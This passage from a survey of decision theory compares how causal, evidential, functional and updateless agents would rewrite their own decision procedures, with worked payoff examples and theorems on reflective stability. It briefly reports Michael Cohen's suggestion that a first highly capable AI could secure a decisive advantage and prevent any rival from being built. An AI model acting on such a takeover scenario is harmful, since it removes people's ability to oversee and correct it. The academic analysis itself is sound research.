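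In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks that his father probably faced the same decision and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and FDT agents in this position have worse lives than CDT agents. The father's choice matters under FDT because both men run the same procedure, even though the son's disposition had no influence on that choice.

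Schwarz thinks an engineer could get most of FDT's advantages by changing what a CDT agent wants. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with that twin, and a proud one refuses to pay blackmailers. Such an agent still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never arises. This is a fair point about building agents, but it leaves open the original question of what a purely selfish agent ought to do.

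He also has a technical objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem can be adapted to FDT. The theorem requires an act to be certain under the supposition that the agent performs it. This condition fails because, if the agent supposes that FDT tells her to refuse the blackmailer, it becomes likely that nobody blackmails her, and then she doesn't refuse anyone.

The philosopher William MacAskill pressed the objection about bad advice further in 2019 with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill her painfully if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that it put the bomb on the left because it expected her to go right. Under FDT, she should take the left box, because agents who do so save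 $100 and almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill, who judges the act by what she can see, finds this absurd because she knows that she will die. Defenders use the disposition measure and reply that the case describes an almost impossible event and that her policy is still the best one to have.

MacAskill also argued that FDT does not reliably recommend one-boxing. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, the predictor might go by nationality. It would then not be running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes. In Sjölander's terms, Δ would be zero. If the predictor were changed little by little until it did simulate the agent, FDT's advice would have to switch at some point, even though the predictor's accuracy need not have changed. MacAskill doubts that such a detail can matter so much. A supporter of FDT could say that the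 difference is real, because only a predictor that tracks the agent's reasoning would change its prediction if she reasoned differently.

### Four meanings of winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni's *Winning isn't enough* examines what someone could mean by telling people to adopt whichever principles win. The essay is mostly about how to form beliefs, but it begins with the choice between decision theories, and its argument applies to both.

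Avoiding exploitation can mean never following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. This requirement rules out fairly little. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe agents with imprecise credences who avoid every sure loss by choosing from a set of permissible plans. An argument from sure losses also assumes that a person's earlier and later choices belong to one decision-maker, which some philosophers deny. On their view, the person who buys on Monday and the person who buys on Tuesday are different agents, and neither is responsible for the other's choices.

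Winning could also mean that a method's results approach the best possible ones after enough attempts. That guarantee is of little use to someone who gets only one attempt, or who cannot observe the outcomes she cares about. A good record is not enough either, because she needs a reason to expect that whatever made the method work will continue. For a decision theory, that reason would include a view about which predictors she is likely to meet and how they work.

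Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when they mean that it recommends what already seemed right to them. Someone may feel sure that refusing to pay is the winning move in a blackmail case and count this in favour of CDT over EDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni do not object to relying on intuitions about principles, and they think every standard of rationality ultimately rests on principles that people accept for reasons other than performance. But an intuition about what the homeowner should do with her letter is still a judgement about the case, not a measurement of the theory's performance, even if someone adds up the payoffs.

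## What would an agent turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure?

An agent could also judge its decision theory for itself. A program that can edit its own code might foresee that its way of choosing will lose it money next week, and install a better one before then. The main argument for convergence is that capable agents would notice such losses and change their procedures to avoid them, whatever theory they started with. If they all arrived at the same procedure, that would be a good reason to think an ideal agent must follow it, and nobody would have to agree on an outside measure of success.

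A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it when free to rewrite itself. CDT and EDT both fail this test in some situations. For the convergence argument to work, their followers would also have to rewrite themselves in the same way.

### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

The $300,000 contract that Everitt and colleagues added to Newcomb's problem shows why a CDT agent would want to change. The $2,000 fine for taking both boxes is larger than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the predictor expects an agent that has signed to take one box. The agents value the four possible plans as follows:

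| | Causal agent | Evidential agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Decline, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Decline, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential agents decline because they will take one box anyway. The causal agent signs, and it has a stronger reason to sign than the table shows. The $501,000 figure is based on an even chance that the box is full, but the agent knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor is reliable. If it took this into account, it would expect only $11,000 without the contract and would pay up to $989,000 to sign. Once the predictor has made its forecast, though, the contract is worthless to a causal agent, because signing can no longer affect what is in the box.

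An agent that can edit its own code can commit itself without a fine. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that may rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. The agent installs cooperation at time 1 because this would cause both copies to cooperate, giving it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, at time 3 each copy treats the other's move as fixed and keeps its disposition to defect. The agent wants the same things at both times, but after the copying it can no longer causally influence the other player's move.

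Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a version with twenty players. Each player can either give $2,000 to every other player or take $5,000 for itself. If you learn in the morning that the other nineteen players will be copies of you made tonight, CDT recommends spending the day hypnotising yourself into cooperating. Everyone then gets $38,000 instead of $5,000. If the copies already exist, CDT gives you no reason to do this.

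A CDT agent that expects many such problems could prepare for all of them at once by adopting the rule "from now on, do whatever I would have committed myself to at this moment". Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT recommends exactly this. The recommendation depends on what the agent expects, since an agent that was sure nobody would ever predict or copy it would gain nothing by changing.

### Two predictors and a coin

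Suppose an agent can rewrite itself once, at time 0. Later it will play Newcomb's problem against two predictors, each of them right 99% of the time. The early predictor scanned the agent before time 0 and predicted from the old code what the agent would install and what the new code would do. The late predictor scans the new code after time 0. At time 0 the agent knows about both predictors but not what either forecasts.

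A CDT agent installs one-boxing for the late predictor and two-boxing for the early one. Its new code will cause the late predictor's forecast, so against that predictor a one-boxing successor would make $990,000 on average and a two-boxing successor $11,000. The early predictor has already made its forecast, which the new code can't affect. By the dominance argument, a two-boxing successor will therefore get $1,000 more whatever the forecast was.

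The agent has a motive to write in an exception for old scans, even though one-boxing works so well against new ones. By its own calculation, the exception earns $1,000 from every early predictor the agent meets and costs nothing.

An EDT agent judges each design by what installing it would be evidence of. Installing one-boxing is equally good evidence that the late predictor will expect one-boxing and that the early predictor did. In both cases the agent expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so its successor takes one box. A UDT agent also takes one box in both cases, without needing to rewrite itself.

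EDT's successor and UDT can act differently in the counterfactual mugging. As before, the predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and on heads it gives $10,000 to an agent that it expects would have paid. Suppose the predictor scans the agent and tosses the coin after time 0, and its forecasts are right 99% of the time. A successor that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900, compared with 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50 for one that refuses. Both the CDT agent and the EDT agent therefore choose a successor that pays.

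If the predictor scanned the agent before time 0 but tosses the coin afterwards, the EDT agent's figures stay the same. The CDT agent now regards the prediction as settled, so it expects the same chance of the $10,000 whichever policy it installs. Since a policy of paying would only cost it another $50 on average, it installs one of refusing. Oesterheld likewise says that a CDT agent binds itself to pay only if the prediction is based on its future self, but he thinks binding oneself is worthwhile as long as one doesn't know how the coin landed.

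Finally, suppose the agent sees the coin land tails before time 0, and the predictor has not yet asked for the money. The CDT and EDT agents give heads a probability of zero, so they install a policy of refusing. The UDT agent still judges policies from before the toss if its prior goes back that far, so it pays.

| | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
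| Newcomb, scan after time 0 | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, scan before time 0 | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Mugging, scan and toss after time 0 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Mugging, scan before and toss after time 0 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Mugging, agent saw tails before time 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Rewriting has made the three agents more alike. An unmodified CDT agent would have taken both boxes in both Newcomb problems, and neither it nor an unmodified EDT agent would ever have paid in the mugging. But the agents still differ in three of the five rows. CDT's successor makes an average total of $1,001,000 across the two Newcomb problems, while the other two agents average $1,980,000 each.

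The EDT agent mainly wants to keep what it learns later from leading it to a worse choice. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker reads the players' answers in the twenty-player game and tells each player that nearly all of the others will defect. Each player's choice then gives little evidence about the others', so they all defect, as he predicted. An EDT agent avoids this if it commits itself to cooperating before it talks to him. For the same reason, an EDT agent that rewrites itself before the termite letter arrives will make itself refuse to pay, which saves it $990 on average.

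An EDT agent that rewrites its own decision procedure may still behave in some of the ways EDT recommends. If the parasite in the kitten problem makes agents more likely to install a fondness for cats, an EDT agent will treat installing that fondness as a sign of infection and install an aversion instead. A CDT agent's successor and a UDT agent would both pet the kitten.

### Son-of-CDT and its fixed birthday

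Son-of-CDT is the usual name for the procedure a CDT agent would install. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an agent that treats the moment when the CDT agent wrote its code as having "magical significance". It chooses as if it controlled everything that is both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. If a predictor meets the successor years later but bases its forecast on an old backup of the original code, the forecast isn't causally downstream of the successor's creation, so the successor takes both boxes.

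Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds also treat time 0 as the special moment. If Son-of-CDT gets another chance to rewrite itself at time 1, it ranks possible designs by how good their policies looked at time 0. It already follows the policy that looked best then, so it has no reason to change and is reflectively stable.

Yudkowsky describes this as there being "multiple fixpoints in decision theory". A fixed point of an operation is something the operation leaves unchanged. Squaring, for example, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and if one keeps squaring a number between them, the result approaches 0. Here the operation is for an agent to replace itself with whatever its present decision procedure recommends. UDT and Son-of-CDT are both fixed points, and a CDT agent that keeps applying the operation arrives at Son-of-CDT, which Yudkowsky calls a weirder system than FDT. He adds that utility functions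 also have multiple fixed points, so an AI system will not necessarily acquire the one we want by improving itself.

CDT does not even lead to a single fixed point, because theLResult depends on when the agent rewrites itself. If a CDT agent rewrites itself at time 0, its successor will take one box against a predictor that scanned it at time 3. A CDT agent that first gets access to its code at time 5 will regard every earlier scan as beyond its control, so its successor will take both boxes against such a predictor.

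Soares and Fallenstein argue that the special moment would be a serious weakness. In their example, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident the agent would pay. The agent can rewrite itself after he copies the code but before he decides. If it rewrote itself to refuse payment, and the researcher could deduce this from the original code, he would not release the virus.

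A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself. It regards the version of itself in the researcher's analysis as a separate agent, whose choice has led or will lead him to release the virus whatever the real agent does. If that version would not rewrite itself, the virus comes anyway, and an agent that had made itself refuse to pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent certain of this would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Son-of-CDT also gives in if the researcher analyses its creator's code.

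They say that EDT has a similar instability. It does, but an EDT agent would do better in this case. If it had not yet seen the virus, it would modify itself to refuse, because doing so would be evidence that the researcher's analysis also ends in a refusal.

### The $9.99 demand

Yudkowsky argues that other agents could keep exploiting CDT's descendants forever. He uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player follows a logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT, and predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent that knows this will offer $9.99 and keep one cent, because otherwise it would get nothing.

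Building a successor that never offers more than $5 would work for the CDT agent if the LDT agent were going to study the successor and adapt to it. But in Yudkowsky's scenario, the LDT agent has already simulated the CDT agent, including its choice of what to build, and found that it gives in. The CDT agent therefore treats the LDT agent's demand as fixed. A stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds a compliant one, as the LDT agent predicted. An agent that saw the simulation as another instance of its own decision procedure could reason that choosing to be stubborn would have made the demand unprofitable.

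Michael Cohen, who was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligent CDT agent would lead to a good outcome, disputed this with Yudkowsky in a 2018 online discussion. He asked which agents would count as the CDT agent's "sons". They can't be all the agents that come after any CDT agent, since there have already been human causal decision theorists. He also asked whether other LDT agents would offer only one cent to an LDT system built by people if one of its makers had an ancestor who followed CDT.

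Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, with properties as well defined as CDT's. Cohen disagreed. He thought a CDT agent would build whatever did best against the adversaries it expected, so the successor could be almost anything. If there were a successor that LDT agents would treat fairly, the CDT agent would build it.

Cohen has a good objection to the idea that LDT agents could recognise CDT's descendants by ancestry alone. The objection is weaker against the simulation scenario, where the LDT agent doesn't need a definition of "son" because it has worked out what this particular agent will build and how that successor will respond to a demand for $9.99.

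Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, questioned how the LDT agent would come to know so much. She pointed out that a successor could hide its history and might convince others that it had always followed something like LDT, or at least leave them unsure. With the right changes to its own code, it would then be safe from exploitation. The payoffs support her point. If the LDT agent could be sure of $5 by asking for an equal split, it would do better by demanding $9.99 only when it put the probability of the other player giving in above 5/9.99, or about 0.5005. A successor that keeps the LDT agent's estimate below one half removes the incentive to make the demand.

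Cohen also argued that the first highly capable AI system might face no rivals. If its abilities were unlimited, it could secure a decisive advantage and prevent any challenger from being built. He admitted that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this, and the argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main claim. An agent has no reason to change its decision theory to fix a weakness that nobody is around to exploit, so Son-of-CDT would still not turn into UDT.

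### Is it a fault to recommend another theory?

Many causal theorists can accept all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), say we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and count it against CDT that it does not. They imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, who might do worse if the "correct" theory persuaded them. But they report that Burgess and Joyce think it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. On that view, an agent that rewrites itself has followed CDT perfectly, because what to install today and what to take next week are separate decisions.

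Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a more careful account of when a theory should recommend itself. He compares the complete strategy a follower of the theory would carry out with the strategies the theory ranks highest. The two can differ for reasons that don't discredit the theory. Someone who knows how a coin landed, but expects to forget before she can bet on it, would prefer to be someone who always bets on that side. An alcoholic's best strategy would be to go to the bar and not drink, but he is right to stay at home because he expects to give in. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same desires and stick to their theory.

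Even then, neither theory always recommends itself. EDT fails to when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Its followers would beforehand rank a strategy of always taking one box higher, but they take both after seeing inside. For CDT, Meacham uses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, though she could have had almost 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces.

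Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself to a plan, not on the theory. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. By binding he means having extra options that lead directly to the outcome of a complete plan, and an agent that can rewrite its code has such options.

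The principle helps EDT more than CDT. An evidential agent who can bind herself commits to taking one box before she looks inside, and in the baseball case she commits to backing the Yankees before the predictor speaks to her, so she does as well as anyone. Binding herself also lets a causal agent stop in time in Satan's Apple. But if a predictor made its forecast before she was born, binding herself can never cause the box to be full, so she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

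Meacham also finds that the evidential agent will bind herself to taking both boxes if her very first credences already include what the boxes contain. He does not think this restores the objection that two-boxers end up poorer, because such an agent never expected one-boxing to make her rich.

He goes on to reject the Binding Principle. A problem with binding options is a different problem from the original, he argues, and it is no help to Eve that she would have done well in some other situation. It would be unfair to blame CDT for her expulsion if every theory led to the same result without binding, but some theories avoid it. His own example is "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act at the start. It ranks each complete strategy *S* by

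V(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × U₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon can stand for either evidential or causal supposition. The agent then performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

Meacham, an academic philosopher, developed cohesive decision theory, which is close to UDT. Its agents choose whole strategies from an early standpoint, but this does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born, an agent following the causal version of the theory takes both boxes, while an agent following the evidential version takes only one. Neither agent would choose to rewrite its decision procedure.

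### Which agents can be shown to keep their design?

Researchers had often said that UDT agents have no reason to rewrite themselves, but nobody had published a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to give one in *Understanding Trust*. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, as a tile repeats across a floor. One stage of an agent trusts a later stage if, given some range of possible modifications to the later stage, it would not prefer to make any of them.

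In 2013, researchers studied agents that must prove an action is safe before taking it. Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong noticed that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on that observation.

Wei Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 picks a complete policy in one calculation. UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time, using its prior credences, and its uncertainty about how it responds elsewhere can lead to a worse choice. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If UDT 1.0 assigns probability *r* to its other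 choice being red, and treats the two choices as independent, red has an expected payoff of $5*r* and green has one of $10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds, while UDT 1.1 chooses green both times.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one main assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness. Suppose a robot could alter its circuits with a soldering iron. For every such action, it could instead pretend, doing something that looks the same from outside but leaves the circuits alone. Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart in which the robot only pretends, and then voluntarily does whatever the modification would have forced it to do. Under Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable,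 because an environment could otherwise punish agents just for keeping their design.

The theorem allows ties, so the agent might still rewrite itself if doing so were just as good as staying the same. The theorem also isn't specific to UDT, since the same proof works for an agent that chooses a complete policy by its causal consequences as judged at time 0, provided those consequences depend only on the agent's outward behavior. Son-of-CDT is such an agent, so it too would have no reason to modify itself.

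Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that has settled everything in one calculation never has to trust a later stage of itself. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 is closer to what they want. Their second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action if Policy Fairness holds and the agent faces no problems like the one with the buttons. The second condition means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must also look at least as good when considered separately. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent approves of its own choices.

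A third theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one other response, and cannot force the agent to modify itself again.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and already having the response it would have forced.
- The agent is certain that its responses come from UDT 1.0, though it need not know what they are.
- The agent is certain that the response it will find best in one situation is also the best one when combined with a good response in the other.
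- The agent expects its procedure's choice in another situation to be worth at least as much as the best choice there.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 again does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, and this time the agent reaches that result by reasoning about its own procedure. Demski and colleagues call the last assumption strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The first assumption is also restrictive, since a real program that could edit its code could change far more than one response. The proof also requires the agent to have credences about its own expected utilities, which raises self-reference problems that Demski and colleagues leave for later work.

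The theorems also leave out the limits on what real agents can compute. An agent that has not yet worked out the consequences of its beliefs may start with almost arbitrary credences, and a policy that looks best by those credences could be a poor one to keep. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on how such an agent reasons would make a more realistic theorem possible. They sketch some possible conditions but have not yet proved such a theorem.

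## Is updatelessness a single end point?

If reflection does push agents towards choosing whole policies in advance, there is a simple argument that they would then stop changing their decision theory. An updateless agent ranks all its policies using one prior and one utility function, and it keeps that ranking whatever it sees later. It therefore has no reason to depart from its plan later, or to bind itself to the plan beforehand. CDT and EDT agents lack this stability because each observation changes the probabilities they use to rank their options.

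The argument works equally well for any prior and any utility function, and the theorem Demski and colleagues proved for UDT 1.1 doesn't depend on a particular choice of either. Applying UDT requires someone to decide which prior to use, how much mathematics that prior already contains, whose interests the utility function measures, and whether to compare policies causally or evidentially. Agents can disagree about all of this and still be updateless, so UDT is a family of theories.

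### Two priors, two permanent answers

Take the counterfactual mugging again, with a perfect predictor, a request for $100 on tails and a smaller prize of $1,000 on heads. If the agent's prior probability of heads is *h*, a policy of paying is worth

1,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*),

which is positive when *h* is above 1/11, or about 9%. An agent with a prior of 50% values paying at $450, and an agent with a prior of 1% values it at −$89. The coin lands tails and both agents see it. The first pays and the second refuses.

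The two agents now agree about everything that has happened. If they had updated on the toss, both would have given heads a probability of zero and refused to pay. Nothing they learn after the toss will make them agree on whether to pay. Suppose that after tails an agent finds some clue with probability *r*, and that the predictor allows for this when predicting what the agent would have done. A policy of paying only after finding the clue is worth *r* times the amount above, so it is still good by the first agent's prior and bad by the second's. Neither agent wants to change, because switching to refusal would have an expected cost of $450 by the first agent's prior, and switching to payment would have an expected cost of $89 by the second's.

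Updateless agents can still take evidence into account. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose twenty practice tosses all land tails, which makes the probability of heads on the next toss 1/22. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same twenty tosses, UDT 1.1 also takes them into account and refuses to pay, because 1/22 is below the 1/11 threshold for paying. If the predictor averages over every sequence of practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays.

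*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives two cases in which relying on a fixed prior looks worse. In the first, the predictor comes back every week forever and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If heads would have brought a prize every week, an updateless agent that pays once will pay every time. Many people who would pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth, though Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, sees nothing wrong with continuing to pay.

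The second case involves an imaginary Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of refusing muggings on Earth. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World probability *q* and Earth probability 1 − *q*. If a policy of paying is worth $450 on Earth, the agent will refuse whenever the lizards' reward is more than 450(1 − *q*)/*q*. This threshold is $450 if *q* is one half and about $450,000 if *q* is 0.001. When the reward is above the threshold, the agent refuses even if it has lived on Earth all its life and is certain that it will never meet a lizard.

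Dai answered that ordinary Bayesian agents can have silly priors too, such as a strong belief in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski thinks UDT has a worse problem, because an updateless agent keeps giving a strange hypothesis its original weight, while an agent that updates can lose confidence in it as evidence comes in. Another reader pointed out that worlds that punish refusal might balance worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but he doubts everything would cancel out.

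A fixed prior can also stop an agent from acting on what it learns about its own values. In Demski's example, an agent thinks it is equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and will later find out which. Making puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows. Waiting to find out and then making whichever it values has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so in this case the agent does act on what it learns.

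Now suppose that, whichever set of values is correct, the agent also cares about what it would have made if the other set had been correct. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while the policy of waiting is still worth 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after discovering that it values puppies.

### A mugging over a digit of pi

A mathematical fact can replace the coin. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi, counting even as heads and odd as tails. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each possibility a probability of 50%, so its expected gain from a policy of paying is $450, as before. It then calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and is asked for $100.

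To pay, this agent has to be logically updateless, which means using the credences it had before it did the calculation. Ignoring its observations is not enough. Under the ordinary laws of probability, a mathematical truth has a probability of 1 from the start, so every coherent prior rules out an even digit.

Someone must then decide how much mathematics the agent's prior should contain. An agent that fixes its prior before calculating the digit pays, while one that fixes it afterwards refuses, and they will disagree permanently. Demski finds paying less attractive for digits near the beginning of pi. Few people would hand over $100 because they once didn't know that the second decimal place is 4, but it is hard to say at which digit between the second and the trillionth an agent should start paying.

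Going back as far as possible doesn't work well. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a mathematical model of an agent that improves its credences about mathematics by thinking longer. The agent's earliest credences can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call them "terrible" as a prior. A policy chosen using those credences would be close to arbitrary.

Logical updatelessness also needs a new definition of a policy. A policy normally assigns an act to each possible observation, but an agent can change its beliefs by thinking, without observing anything. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's full list of credences as its observation. But at any time, a logical inductor has credences about only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all of those credences would be far too long to be one of them. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra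 rules for such long sentences. Demski and Martín Soto had also tried to build an updateless theory on logical induction, but Demski and his colleagues say the result was not very good.

Soto thinks these difficulties reflect a trade-off that no cleverer theory can remove. Knowing the digit helps an agent wherever the digit matters, but if the agent lets its choices depend on the digit, it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have existed had the digit been even. The agent can't escape this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. If the agent knew in advance that the digit would be useful only in a quiz, it could plan to use it only there, but agents rarely know this much about their future. Soto therefore doubts that highly capable agents would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

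Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents don't have to avoid information. In his view, an agent learns by responding to new facts as its past self would have wanted, so it can look at anything without coming into conflict with that past self. Soto agrees that the agent can look, but argues that its prior determines which facts may change its behaviour, and that these facts will differ between agents with different priors. If such agents meet, they may fail to coordinate even though each is carrying out the best plan by its own prior.

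In a discussion of Demski's essay, Soto says that agents must either update and become vulnerable to harmful information, or refuse to update and remain "entrenched forever". Demski hopes for a compromise in which an agent pays some muggers and refuses others. Soto answers that this divides the cases between the two options, but the agent must still choose one in each case. This seems right for any single fact, although an agent that divides the cases well could still do better than one that always updates or never does.

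### Values that refer to "me" and "now"

Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, writes that he is no longer sure UDT is on the right track. UDT at first seemed to solve several problems at once, but he now thinks it mainly revealed new ones, and he lists seven. One is how to define what would follow if a program gave a different output. Another is that UDT assumes agents can read their own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should judge whether someone else's choice depends on the same reasoning as theirs. Dai also says game theory is more confusing for updateless agents than for CDT agents. The other problems concern selfishness, copies, mixed populations and the timing of commitments.

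Selfish values are a problem for UDT because it assigns utility to complete histories of the world, and a history does not mark anyone as "me". In the discussion of an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives the example of a selfish person who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the person doesn't know which copy she will be, so she values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 1, and wants the choosing copy to pick the second. But after the copying, the choosing copy prefers one unit for itself to nothing. A selfish person who could rewrite herself would therefore want to become less selfish before being copied.

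In the post, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, as AIXI does. It could stop caring about other people once their observations differ from its own. Neither of these agents is reflectively stable. The third agent has a detailed description of itself written into its utility function from the start, so it always cares about whoever fits that description. This agent is stable, but people are not born with such a description in their brains.

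A person who wanted to become updateless could freeze her present selfish values, or she could return to the values she had before her observations made her selfish and no longer be selfish at all. Both results would be stable, so she couldn't use stability to choose between them.

Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, thinks rational agents could settle this among themselves. She argues that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to care about them is irrational. She compares it to the impatience that leads someone to make plans and then abandon them. Her argument is reasonable for a person who expects to be copied, but less convincing for a copy that already exists and never agreed to anything.

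The question also affects how an agent should bet when it doesn't know how many copies of it exist. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that the right decision depends on whether the copies are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Suppose a fair coin creates one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails, and each copy may pay *x* dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If the purchase is judged before the toss, an agent that cares about the copies' total wealth expects to gain 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*, so it buys at any price below about 67 cents. An agent that cares about their average wealth expects to gain 0.5 − *x*, so it buys only below 50 cents. Dai accepts that UDT turns a question about probability into one about preferences, but he asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

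### Comparing policies when correlations change

Updateless agents can also disagree about what a policy brings about. For example, followers of the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory disagree about this with followers of the evidential version. Demski and colleagues compare policies evidentially, by conditioning on the agent having each policy.

Even an updateless evidential agent might want to rewrite itself. A reader of Demski's essay argued that an agent's later decisions may be correlated with different things than its earlier decisions are. Suppose a person programs an AI system that will have to make a choice a thousand years from now. Her decision about the program may resemble the decisions of other people and other evolved species, while the system's own choice may have more in common with the choices of other advanced AI systems. If she left the choice to the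 system, it would take account of correlations that don't apply to her decision. She might therefore prefer to make the choice herself in advance, even if the system shared her prior and decision theory.

Demski replied that a proof of stability has to assume this away by requiring the agent to treat an act as having the same correlations as an earlier modification that forces it. He thinks such assumptions are acceptable in a first theorem, much as one might test a theory on easy cases. The reader thought it was a big assumption that might often fail in practice. If it fails, an updateless evidential agent may not be a fixed point.

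### When a causal agent would rather stay as it is

In one of Dai's puzzles, a CDT agent does not want to become updateless. In a large population, 90% of agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody can tell who follows which theory. The agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

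If UDT agents treat their choices as linked, they cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT agent that turned itself into a cooperating UDT agent would lose about 1 per game.

Some readers of Dai's post answered that it is always useful to have others wrongly think your choice is linked to theirs, so the example is not a special weakness of UDT. Dai replied that nobody is deceived, because everyone knows how many CDT agents there are. He also pointed out that the smaller group does not always have the advantage, since a single UDT agent among CDT agents would do no better than they do. The puzzle matters because UDT's supporters often argue that other agents would want to adopt it, and these CDT agents have a good reason not to.

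Kosoy doubts that any theory could win in every such case. Her example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sensible agent swerves against a rock that can only go straight. But two copies of the same agent can't both go straight without crashing, so on average each does worse against its copy than the rock does against the agent.

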